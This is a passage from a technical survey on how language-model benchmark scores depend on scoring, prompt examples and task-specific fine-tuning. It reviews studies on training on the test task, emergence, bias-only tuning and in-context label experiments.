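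Some of the variation comes from the scoring, not the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. It was half a point when a second model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were right, and human markers mostly agreed with those judgments. Better scoring can remove much of the problem without training, at least for the instruction-tuned models in this experiment, but a base model may not write an answer that anyone can mark.

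### Training on the test task

If developers prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees, comparisons between models will be unfair even with an ideal prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) set out to measure this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require test questions to appear in the training data. The developers of Qwen, for example, included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to resemble question answering more closely. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on benchmark performance. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a more direct method, selecting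 web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practices as acceptable, or at least impossible to prevent. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. All the models got five solved examples in the prompt. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time, and fitted the equation

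$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $C$ is the pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In the equation, a model only guesses until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c_e$. Beyond it, accuracy rises linearly with $\log C$, with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the average lead of the newer models over older models with the same compute.

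Compute matters more here than size. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters but trained on only 2 trillion tokens, using about $8.4\times10^{23}$ operations. Their compute is nearly equal, so the equation would attribute any large difference between them to Llama 3 8B being newer.

With frozen weights, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models, going through the training data three times. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some rose from chance to well above it. The remaining gap was small and not statistically significant on either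 benchmark, with the newer models half a point behind on MMLU.

Fine-tuning could also have closed the gap by damaging the newer models. The standard learning rate lowered the accuracy of several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers had to use a rate ten times smaller. To check for this damage, they gave each newer model whichever of five learning rates produced its best MMLU score and kept the older models' original rates. The newer models then led by half a point, which was still not significant.

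Fine-tuning the models before testing them also changed their rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. Before fine-tuning, every model in the Pythia family scored at chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models scored far better than their compute would predict. After fine-tuning, the relationship between compute and score was nearly the same for both families.

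### Recreating the gap

The match between newer models and fine-tuned older ones could be a coincidence, and researchers can't check most newer models' training data because it is private. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They left one set unchanged and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones with a single pass through the task data. The copies outperformed the unchanged models by about as much as the newer models had, or slightly more. When the researchers fine-tuned both sets further, the lead disappeared. So training on the task is enough to create a gap of this size, and fine-tuning both sets before comparing them can remove an advantage known to come from such training.

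The researchers could also create the gap by changing a test's format. ARC-Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the full answers without listing them in the prompt. With this scoring, the newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When they presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions removed this lead too.

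The researchers also tried the reverse, using cloze scoring for MMLU, and the newer models' lead became small and insignificant. If the newer models had memorised the test questions or known more facts, they should have led in both formats, so their advantage was mainly in handling lettered options.

This is strong evidence that a frozen score partly measures familiarity with the test, but it is less clearly an argument for fine-tuning, because cloze scoring removed the newer models' lead on MMLU without any training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for tracking knowledge in smaller models. But GSM8K requires a worked solution, and no equally simple change of format would remove the newer models' lead on it.

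### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models perform at chance and larger ones improve sharply beyond some scale. MMLU was a standard example. Among the older models, scores began to rise at about $10^{22}$ operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. When the models were first trained on 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about $6\times10^{20}$, the scale of Pythia 410M. By this estimate, models with well under a tenth of the compute could do better than chance after fine-tuning, although without it they appeared to know nothing on the test.

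The rise also became smoother. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before the training and 95% after it. An earlier explanation of emergence was that accuracy gives no credit to a model whose probability for the right answer is rising but is not yet the highest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which does give such credit because it measures the squared error of the probabilities, but the sharp rise on MMLU remained. Frozen scores could therefore mislead evaluators who want to predict what larger models will do, even with a more sensitive measure.

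### Training on a few examples

When a model is fine-tuned on a hundred thousand questions, it is hard to tell what it learned from them and what it already knew. Some of the better evidence that fine-tuning reveals existing knowledge comes from experiments that use a few dozen examples and train very few weights.

He, Cho and Glass (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Few-shot Knowledge Probing for Pretrained Language Models*, tested RoBERTa-large on 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born. They noticed that models often gave the wrong kind of answer to hand-written prompts and thought that a few examples might make the question clearer. For each type of fact, they used 10, 20 or 40 examples, including those used to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on the rest.

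One of their methods was bias-only tuning. A typical layer in a network computes

$$h' = W h + b,$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ is a large matrix, and the bias $b$ is a list of numbers that does not depend on the input. Bias-only tuning freezes every $W$ and trains only the biases, about 0.1% of the model's weights. Within one layer, a change to $b$ shifts the output by the same amount for every question. That makes it a natural way to tell the model what kind of answer to give, and a clumsy way to store separate facts about separate people. Later layers can turn the same shift into different effects on different questions, so the restriction is not absolute.

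| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt from an existing collection | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| Trained prompt vectors, starting from a hand-written prompt | 49.4 | 49.7 | 52.5 |
| Examples in the prompt (best of three templates) | 49.0 | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 49.1 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Bias-only tuning | 49.2 | 52.4 | 54.5 |

The table gives the percentage of facts recalled. The examples made a large difference, but whether the model trained on them or read them in its prompt mattered much less. Bias-only tuning scored 0.2 points higher than examples in the prompt with ten facts, and 2.4 points higher with forty. On harder questions that join two facts, such as which product a person's employer makes, the model scored 14.4% with no examples. Ten examples in a hand-written prompt raised this to 47.5%, and bias-only tuning with the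 same prompt wording raised it to 44.6%. With twenty examples, the hand-written prompt scored 44.0% and bias-only tuning scored 51.4%.

The training might only have made common answers such as "London" more likely, an error that fine-tuning can cause in factual recall. He and colleagues checked this by training only the final output bias, which adds a fixed number to each word's score and so can do little except favour some words over others. The results were far worse than when they trained all the biases. They conclude that training all the biases changed the model's inner workings in a way that made stored facts easier to reach, and the result fits that conclusion well.

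Bias-only tuning had a much larger advantage in classification. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2021) used 16 training examples for each label and another 16 to decide when to stop training. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on four tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, MNLI and RTE test inference, and SST-2 is the set of film reviews. In the last column, the input contained only the text and a blank, with no task wording.

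| Task | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning with a new head | Bias-only tuning | Bias-only tuning, no task wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 49.2 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| MNLI | 48.0 | 39.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| RTE | 60.7 | 54.5 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 84.1 | 72.9 | 92.1 | 89.6 |

After training, the wording of the prompt hardly mattered on most of these tasks. Logan and colleagues also searched for better prompts with the weights frozen, but this did not close the gap. However, RoBERTa-large has only about 330 million parameters, and learning from examples in a prompt works best in much larger models, so the size of fine-tuning's advantage here is weak evidence about current models. These tests also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so a model could have gained partly by learning shortcuts.

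### Training with a single right answer

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use a method that gives the model almost no information about the right answers. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first trains on one solved problem and is rewarded for reaching the right answer in the expected form. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, attempting each one 32 times and earning a reward for each attempt that agrees with the most common answer.

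Suppose a model gets a problem right in 12 of 32 attempts, for an average score of 38%, and its wrong answers are all different. Training it towards its most common answer can raise that score close to 100%, even though the training doesn't use the correct answer. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training makes the model give that wrong answer more often. The method therefore measures roughly how often a model's most common answer is right once it has learned the format.

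Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had the same two-stage training, the gap almost vanished. A base version of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while a fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The earlier scores came from other papers, which may have run the tests differently, and this could explain some of the change. One model that had learned from the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 still stayed ahead, so its training had probably given it more than familiarity with the task.

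Training on the test questions, even without answers, could cause overfitting. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the 500 problems and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

The method also raised scores in medicine. Given a patient's history and test results, Gemma-3-1B chose the right diagnosis 21.9% of the time before training, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% afterward. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The first stage was essential. Without the solved example, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the reward required only that its responses agree with each other.

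### Revealed or taught

The 100,000 practice questions probably didn't teach the models much of what MMLU tests. They contain about 30 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the smallest pretraining set among the 56 models. Wang and Heckel point out that they are largely reading-comprehension questions, where the passage supplies the answer, so they would be a poor way to learn law or medicine. Pretraining compute also predicted accuracy very well after the models trained on these questions. If the questions had supplied most of the knowledge, models with very different pretraining should have ended up with more similar accuracy.

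But the models clearly learned more than how to answer with a letter. A frozen model can usually pick up a format from about ten examples, whereas the smaller models kept improving on MMLU over tens of thousands. Even if training taught them few facts, it probably taught them to compare the options and match the best one to its letter, a skill they had lacked. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because 600,000 practice problems could teach the skill that GSM8K measures.

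Held-out facts provide the most direct control, as they did in the retraining experiment on invented people. No training question should give away a test answer in different words. Ideally, the training and test facts also have no answers in common, so that scores can't improve just because the model learned which answers are frequent. This control works less well for skills, since a skill learned on one problem is supposed to carry over to the next.

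If training examples mainly clarify the task, accuracy should rise quickly as examples are added and then level off. It should keep rising if the examples supply facts that the test requires, because a larger training set covers more of them. In the experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy levelled off at 57.5% with around 200 examples, although up to 1,000 facts of each type were available. We would expect this if the training made the question clear and the model did not know the remaining answers. Accuracy can also level off when a model has learned a shortcut, so the model should also be tested on held-out or OOD questions.

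An evaluator could also train an untrained network of the same size on the same data. Any score above chance would show what the data alone can teach. The nearest equivalent for MMLU comes from the smallest Pythia models. According to the fitted threshold, models below about 410 million parameters stayed at chance even after 64,000 practice questions, so the questions alone teach very little of what MMLU requires. But small models are also weak learners, so a large network with hardly any pretraining would be a better comparison.

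Even with that control, a well-pretrained model may learn a new skill from examples that would be useless to an untrained one, and the comparison would then count the whole gain as prior knowledge. Training another copy on shuffled answers would help by showing how much of the gain comes from the format alone. Logan and colleagues replaced label words such as "great" with random ones, and prompt-based fine-tuning still beat a new head on several tasks. No model could have known beforehand what a random label word meant, so the model must have learned the mapping from the examples, whatever it already understood about the text.

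### Ranking models or measuring one

A fair ranking does not require an answer to this question. If task training raises every model's score by the same amount $t$, then

$$s_1 - s_2 = (k_1 + t) - (k_2 + t) = k_1 - k_2,$$

where $k$ is what each model could do before and $s$ is its score afterwards. The difference between the models is right, but each score is too high by $t$ as a measure of what the model knew. If some models learn more from the same data, the ranking also depends on how well they learn.

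Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* and say they are measuring a model's "potential". They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on average. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, so the method may do less well on benchmarks that haven't been screened this way.

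They also argue that the rankings reflect something the models already had. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each base model predicted new text from Wikipedia and two other sources. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning ($\tau$ = 0.78). This agreement is good evidence that the rankings are not an accident of the fine-tuning. But it does not show that the fine-tuned scores measure knowledge the models had before it, because we would see the same agreement if models that predict text well also learn faster.

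For someone choosing a model to adapt, learning quickly is an advantage, and it hardly matters whether the model already had a skill or picked it up during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning models before measuring them may also make leaderboards harder to game. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, this approach leads to a stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality, whereas current benchmarks have no such outcome.

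The evaluator still has to choose the training data, and this can matter as much as the choice of prompt. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one base model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, which uses a single solved example, accuracy varied by less than one point when they changed that example. Fine-tuning also takes time. Fine-tuning a small model for GSM8K and then testing it took about 32 times as long as testing it directly. In addition, some commercial providers do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

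An evaluator who wants to find out what a particular model knew needs the controls as well as the higher score. Prompting gives a lower bound, but a fine-tuned score isn't necessarily an upper bound, because training can also make a model lose answers. If a little training greatly improves recall of held-out facts, testing the frozen model underestimated what it knew, and the difference in scores roughly shows by how much. Safety evaluators also fine-tune models to estimate the upper limit of an ability, and for that purpose it matters much less whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

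## Whether examples in the prompt reveal knowledge or supply it

A model can learn from examples in a prompt as well as from examples in a training set. Putting eight labelled film reviews in a prompt changes no weights, but the model may still learn something new from them. If it does, a high score is no longer a lower bound on what the model knew before it saw the reviews.

### Recognising a task and learning one

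Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, in which the examples show a model which familiar task to do, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new rule that links inputs to labels. Suppose a prompt labels each review "positive" or "negative". The model has probably seen many such reviews in pretraining, so the examples only have to indicate that it should judge sentiment. If the labels are 7 and 4 instead, the model has to work out the rule from the examples, because nothing in pretraining connects good reviews with 7.

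They define pure task recognition by an equation:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The left side is the probability of answer $y$ when the model sees example texts $x_i$ paired with their labels $y_i$. The right side is the probability of the same answer when the model sees the same texts and labels, but not which label belongs to which text. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the examples would not change the model's answers.

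### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how recognition could arise from pretraining. Documents have a structure that the text never states. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues argue that it treats a prompt the same way. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 infers that nationalities are wanted and continues with "Polish". They write this as

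$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}),$$

where a concept is a candidate task. The model averages the answers it would give under each task, weighted by how likely the prompt makes that task.

With only two candidate tasks, odds are easier to work with. Suppose a model initially assigns a 20% probability to the nationality task and 80% to the occupation task, or odds of 1 to 4 for nationality. Each example is eight times as likely under the nationality task (a probability of 0.4 against 0.05), so each one multiplies those odds by eight. Suppose also that the model would answer "Polish" for Curie with probability 0.7 if it assigned all its probability to the nationality task, and 0.02 if it assigned it all to the occupation task.

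| Examples | Odds for nationality | Belief in nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | 16% |
| One | 2 to 1 | 67% | 47% |
| Two | 16 to 1 | 94% | 66% |

The right answer becomes four times as likely, although neither example mentions Curie. The 0.7 represents what the model knows about her, and it stays the same. If all in-context learning worked like this, examples would be an ideal measuring tool, since they would only bring a score closer to what the model already knew.

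Real models accumulate evidence more slowly than this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of the odds formula to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and two models of similar size, given up to 128 examples. The models' answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. But to fit the answers, the formula had to give each new example less weight than the one before.

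Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the weight on every wrong task shrinks towards zero and the predictions become as good as possible. The proof assumes that the task was among those in the pretraining data, and that each example's evidence about the task outweighs the confusion caused by the prompt's odd form. For instance, a prompt might follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", which a real biography would hardly do. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also model pretraining as a mixture of tasks, and conclude that in-context learning involves identifying a task more than learning it. These proofs show that a model could do well from examples by recognition alone, but because their assumptions leave no new task to learn, they can't show that models never learn one.

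### What happens when the labels are wrong

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the pairing of texts and labels in a prompt's examples matters. They gave six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Then they replaced every example's label with a random one from the permitted set. Scores generally fell by no more than 5 points, and by about 2 on average. The models still did much better with these examples than with none.

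Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, several of the models lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Prompts with only the texts or only the labels did about as well as prompts with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the link between texts and labels in pretraining, and that zero-shot scores had understated this. There were exceptions to the averages, the largest being a loss of nearly 14 points for the model GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

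Pan and colleagues then varied model size and the number of examples, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. They compared correct labels with random ones and with abstract ones, such as numbers. They reassigned the abstract labels for every prompt and used them without instructions. A model given random labels can only recognize the task, while one given abstract labels has to learn the mapping from the examples.

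With random labels, the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points given eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the proper labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose much more slowly for natural language inference than for sentiment.

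These models learned a small rule. Two numbers can be assigned to two classes in only two ways, so choosing the right assignment takes a single bit of information once the model has detected that the reviews differ in sentiment. The ability to tell a good review from a bad one still came from pretraining. Pan and colleagues also concede that a model might handle the new labels by matching the pattern to something from pretraining, which would make its "learning" a more advanced form of recognition.

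Swapped labels, such as "negative" on every good review, contradict what the model already knows. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models followed the swapped labels, so their accuracy against the true labels fell below chance, while small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned swapped labels well enough to beat guessing, but their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels, even when examples filled the whole prompt.

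### Label experiments on newer models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples with either correct or swapped labels. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the true labels. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | No examples | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
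| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| MNLI (inference) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

The labels in the prompt evidently affect this model's accuracy. On film reviews, where the model hardly needed examples, eight examples with swapped labels halved its accuracy. But on QQP, even examples with swapped labels raised accuracy by 31 points, so most of the gain there can't have come from pairing inputs with the correct labels.

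Swapped labels are a harsher test than random ones because they consistently support a wrong rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested two models with just over a billion parameters and found that correct labels helped them little more than random ones. Both models still learned the new rule when the labels were consistently swapped and the swapped answers were counted as correct. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model that stays accurate with them can manage without one, but it might still have learned a rule if the examples had contained it.

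Recognition and learning also seem to depend on different parts of the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They ranked the heads by how strongly each pushed the output towards the set of labels as a whole, and separately by how strongly each favoured the right label over the others. Removing the top 3% of heads in the first ranking from Llama3-8B cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% in the second lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still permitted labels.

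The same researchers recorded the recognition heads' outputs during few-shot prompts, combined them into a single vector, and added that vector to the model's internal state during zero-shot prompts. Accuracy rose to about the few-shot level. Since they added the same vector for every question, it could not have held the answers to individual questions. This is good evidence that the model scored low on these classification tasks in the zero-shot setting mostly because it failed to recognise the task. When the model had to write a review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed set of answers, the learning heads helped more.

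Some recent models hardly need examples even for mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, noticed that common scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer to a GSM8K problem, although the prompt had told the model to put its answer in a box. Examples appeared to help because they led models to end with the answer. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, Qwen2.5 models usually did no better with eight worked examples than with none, and often did slightly worse. In most settings, replacing the words of the worked solutions with "XXX" did little harm to accuracy. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, solved more problems with examples, and Cheng and colleagues think the worked steps supplied reasoning that those models could not produce alone.

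*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for two models that process sound. The models kept to the required answer format just as well when the labels were shuffled among the example recordings. The paper concludes that they used the examples mostly to establish the format and the possible labels.

The newest label experiments used open models with at most about 34 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found that task learning grows with model size, so the largest commercial models may well learn more from a prompt than these results suggest.

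### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, as we would expect if the examples only identify the task. Current models can read far longer prompts, and some continue to improve with more examples.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, put up to 128 examples in the prompt. On classification tasks, accuracy rose steadily with more examples. On mathematics and detective stories, where each example included a worked solution, reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently, but models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning gave erratic results. Even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse with more examples. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 geometry examples to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning before each answer. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the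 same 128 examples.

Chung and colleagues also chose examples by how closely they resembled the test question. For customer queries to a bank, the most similar examples worked best, probably because similar queries often have the same label and the model can copy it. An evaluator who selects examples this way may be supplying the answer. In mathematics and the detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, since two problems can look alike but need different methods. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew. Chung and colleagues take these results as evidence that reasoning models learn procedures from the prompt. The results fit that explanation, but a long set of solutions could also lead a model to use methods it had already learned.

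More examples do not always improve performance. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose, peaked and then dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, even in the larger models. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), on translation for languages with little data, cites earlier findings that the longest prompt is often not the best. A model may also pick up information from a prompt but fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to infer the layout of an unfamiliar space from sequences of moves through it. Open models represented the layout internally but could rarely apply it to a further task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better, especially when the layout was a simple line, but still had difficulty.

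Giving a frozen model 128 worked solutions in its prompt is close to giving it a short course. Its score is a fair measure of what it can do with that help, but a much weaker measure of what it could do before.

### Rules from outside the pretraining tasks

The Bayesian proofs assume that the task was in the pretraining data. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested what happens when it wasn't. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on number problems, so they knew exactly which tasks were in each model's training data.

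Each task is a vector of ten weights, $w$, and the right answer for an input $x$ is $y = w^{\top}x$. A prompt contains up to 50 inputs, with answers for all but the last, and the model has to predict the missing answer. The weight vector always has length one, so every task is a point on a sphere. Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks only from a cap within an angle $\phi$ of one pole, then tested the model on tasks from the whole sphere.

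When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the models did well on new tasks inside it and poorly on tasks far outside it. When it extended further, they did equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where they had never seen a task. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions as in ten, and for networks with two, three or ten layers. It rose to about 135° when the answers contained noise and in a classification version of the problem.

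The number of training tasks mattered too. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the size of the cap, and found three regimes. With too few tasks, a model memorised them and could not solve new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, it solved new tasks only inside the cap. With many tasks from a wide cap, it solved tasks anywhere on the sphere.

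This result goes against the simplest Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian learner whose prior includes only tasks from the cap can at best choose the task inside the cap that is nearest to the true one. The transformers did better than that on distant tasks. With wide caps, their accuracy was close to that of least squares, a standard method that fits weights to data without favouring any direction. The narrow models needed fewer examples than least squares on the tasks they had specialised in.

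The experiment's setting is very different from that of language models. The unseen tasks were linear, like the seen ones, and a cap of 120° already contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions (75% in three). Goddard and colleagues point out that other studies found transformers failing under other shifts, for example when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. There is also no agreed way to measure the angle between, say, translation and legal reasoning. But the experiment does show that varied pretraining can give a network a general method for fitting rules to examples. Language models have had extremely varied pretraining, so an evaluator can't assume that examples only select among tasks the model already knows.

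### Keeping the lesson out of the prompt

How much a model can learn from the examples in a prompt depends on what the test measures. A model can't work out when a physicist was born from the birth years of five others, but it could learn what labels mean from five labelled reviews, or a method from five worked proofs. A few-shot score is therefore closest to a true lower bound on what the model already knew when the test covers separate facts, and furthest from one when it covers rules and skills.

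To test factual knowledge, the evaluator can use examples that share the test's format but contain none of the tested facts, like the lists of names and dates described earlier. These examples may still make guessing easier. A list of twentieth-century physicists, for instance, narrows a birth year to a few decades, so the evaluator should also check how often a plausible guess from the examples alone would be right. Choosing examples from an unrelated subject removes such hints, but Min and colleagues' results with unrelated texts suggest that it can also lower the score of a model that knows the answers.

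For classification, the evaluator can shuffle the labels among the examples. If the score hardly changes, the model did not need the correct pairings, and its knowledge of the rule probably came from earlier training. If the score drops sharply, the model may have been learning the rule from the correct labels, or it may have known the rule but followed the wrong labels, as Llama-3.1-8B did with film reviews.

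Shuffling the existing labels is safer than drawing new ones at random, because a random draw can give every example the same label. With two labels and four examples, this happens one time in eight. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how badly it can distort a score. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six small base models correctly identified descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time. Liu scored only the dog questions, so this is the worst case. In one of the models, the middle layers still represented the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it. Assorted nonsense labels were no better as a control, because the models then gave the word "dog" a probability below 0.2%.

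A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, so the difference between its score and a few-shot prompt's score is an upper limit on how much the examples could have taught the model. That difference also includes any help the examples gave in recognising the task and any scoring errors, which accounted for most of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. Adding examples one at a time does not fully separate these effects, because a slow rise in the score can mean either that the model is learning or that it initially assigned the right task a very low probability.

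Comparing how well a model learns from correct and swapped labels can detect knowledge that a zero-shot test misses. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applied one of the two disturbances to a model's activations and asked the model which it was, then added examples to the prompt with the labels either correct or swapped. Both sets of examples teach a consistent rule, so a model with no prior knowledge of what the labels meant should learn from them equally well. Qwen3-32B learned better from the correct labels. Gemma 4 31B showed a weaker preference for them, possibly because of knowledge too weak to affect its zero-shot answers. The comparison can show that a model had some knowledge before the prompt, but not how much of the final score is due to it.

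None of this works well for skills that take several steps, because a worked solution to a mathematics problem still demonstrates a method when an evaluator pairs it with a different problem. The cleanest test of these skills is a zero-shot prompt that states the answer format, with scoring that accepts a right answer however the model writes it. This test may underestimate older models, but it seems to lower recent models' scores only slightly.

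## Whether in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning

Direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning have produced conflicting results about which generalises better to data from other sources. A very large comparison in 2022 favoured prompting. Two later ones, which gave both methods the same models and examples, found that fine-tuning did about as well or better. When the model had to reason from new facts, prompting again did much better. The results differ mostly because the experiments held different things equal between the two methods and counted different things as a distribution shift.

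### Effective robustness in question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, was the in-distribution dataset and supplied all the examples for training and prompting. The other 15 datasets were OOD, with passages from New York Times articles, Amazon reviews, film plots, medical articles and other sources. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that contains some of the right words.

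Nearly every model did worse outside SQuAD. Models with higher SQuAD scores usually had higher OOD scores too, so a comparison of OOD scores alone would partly show which models were better overall. To remove this effect, Awadalla and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness, which comes from research on image classifiers. They plotted each fully fine-tuned model's SQuAD score against its average OOD score and fitted a trend line. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that line:

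$$\rho(f) = \text{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{ID}(f)).$$

Here $\beta(\text{ID}(f))$ is the OOD score that the line predicts from the model's SQuAD score. The trend is roughly straight only on a logit scale, which replaces a score $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers about the same distance as a rise from 50% to 68%.

Suppose the line predicts an OOD score of 55 for models that score 80 on SQuAD, and 65 for models that score 92. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 65 OOD has an effective robustness of 10 points. A fine-tuned model that scores 92 on SQuAD and 65 OOD has an effective robustness of zero, although it does just as well OOD and better on SQuAD.

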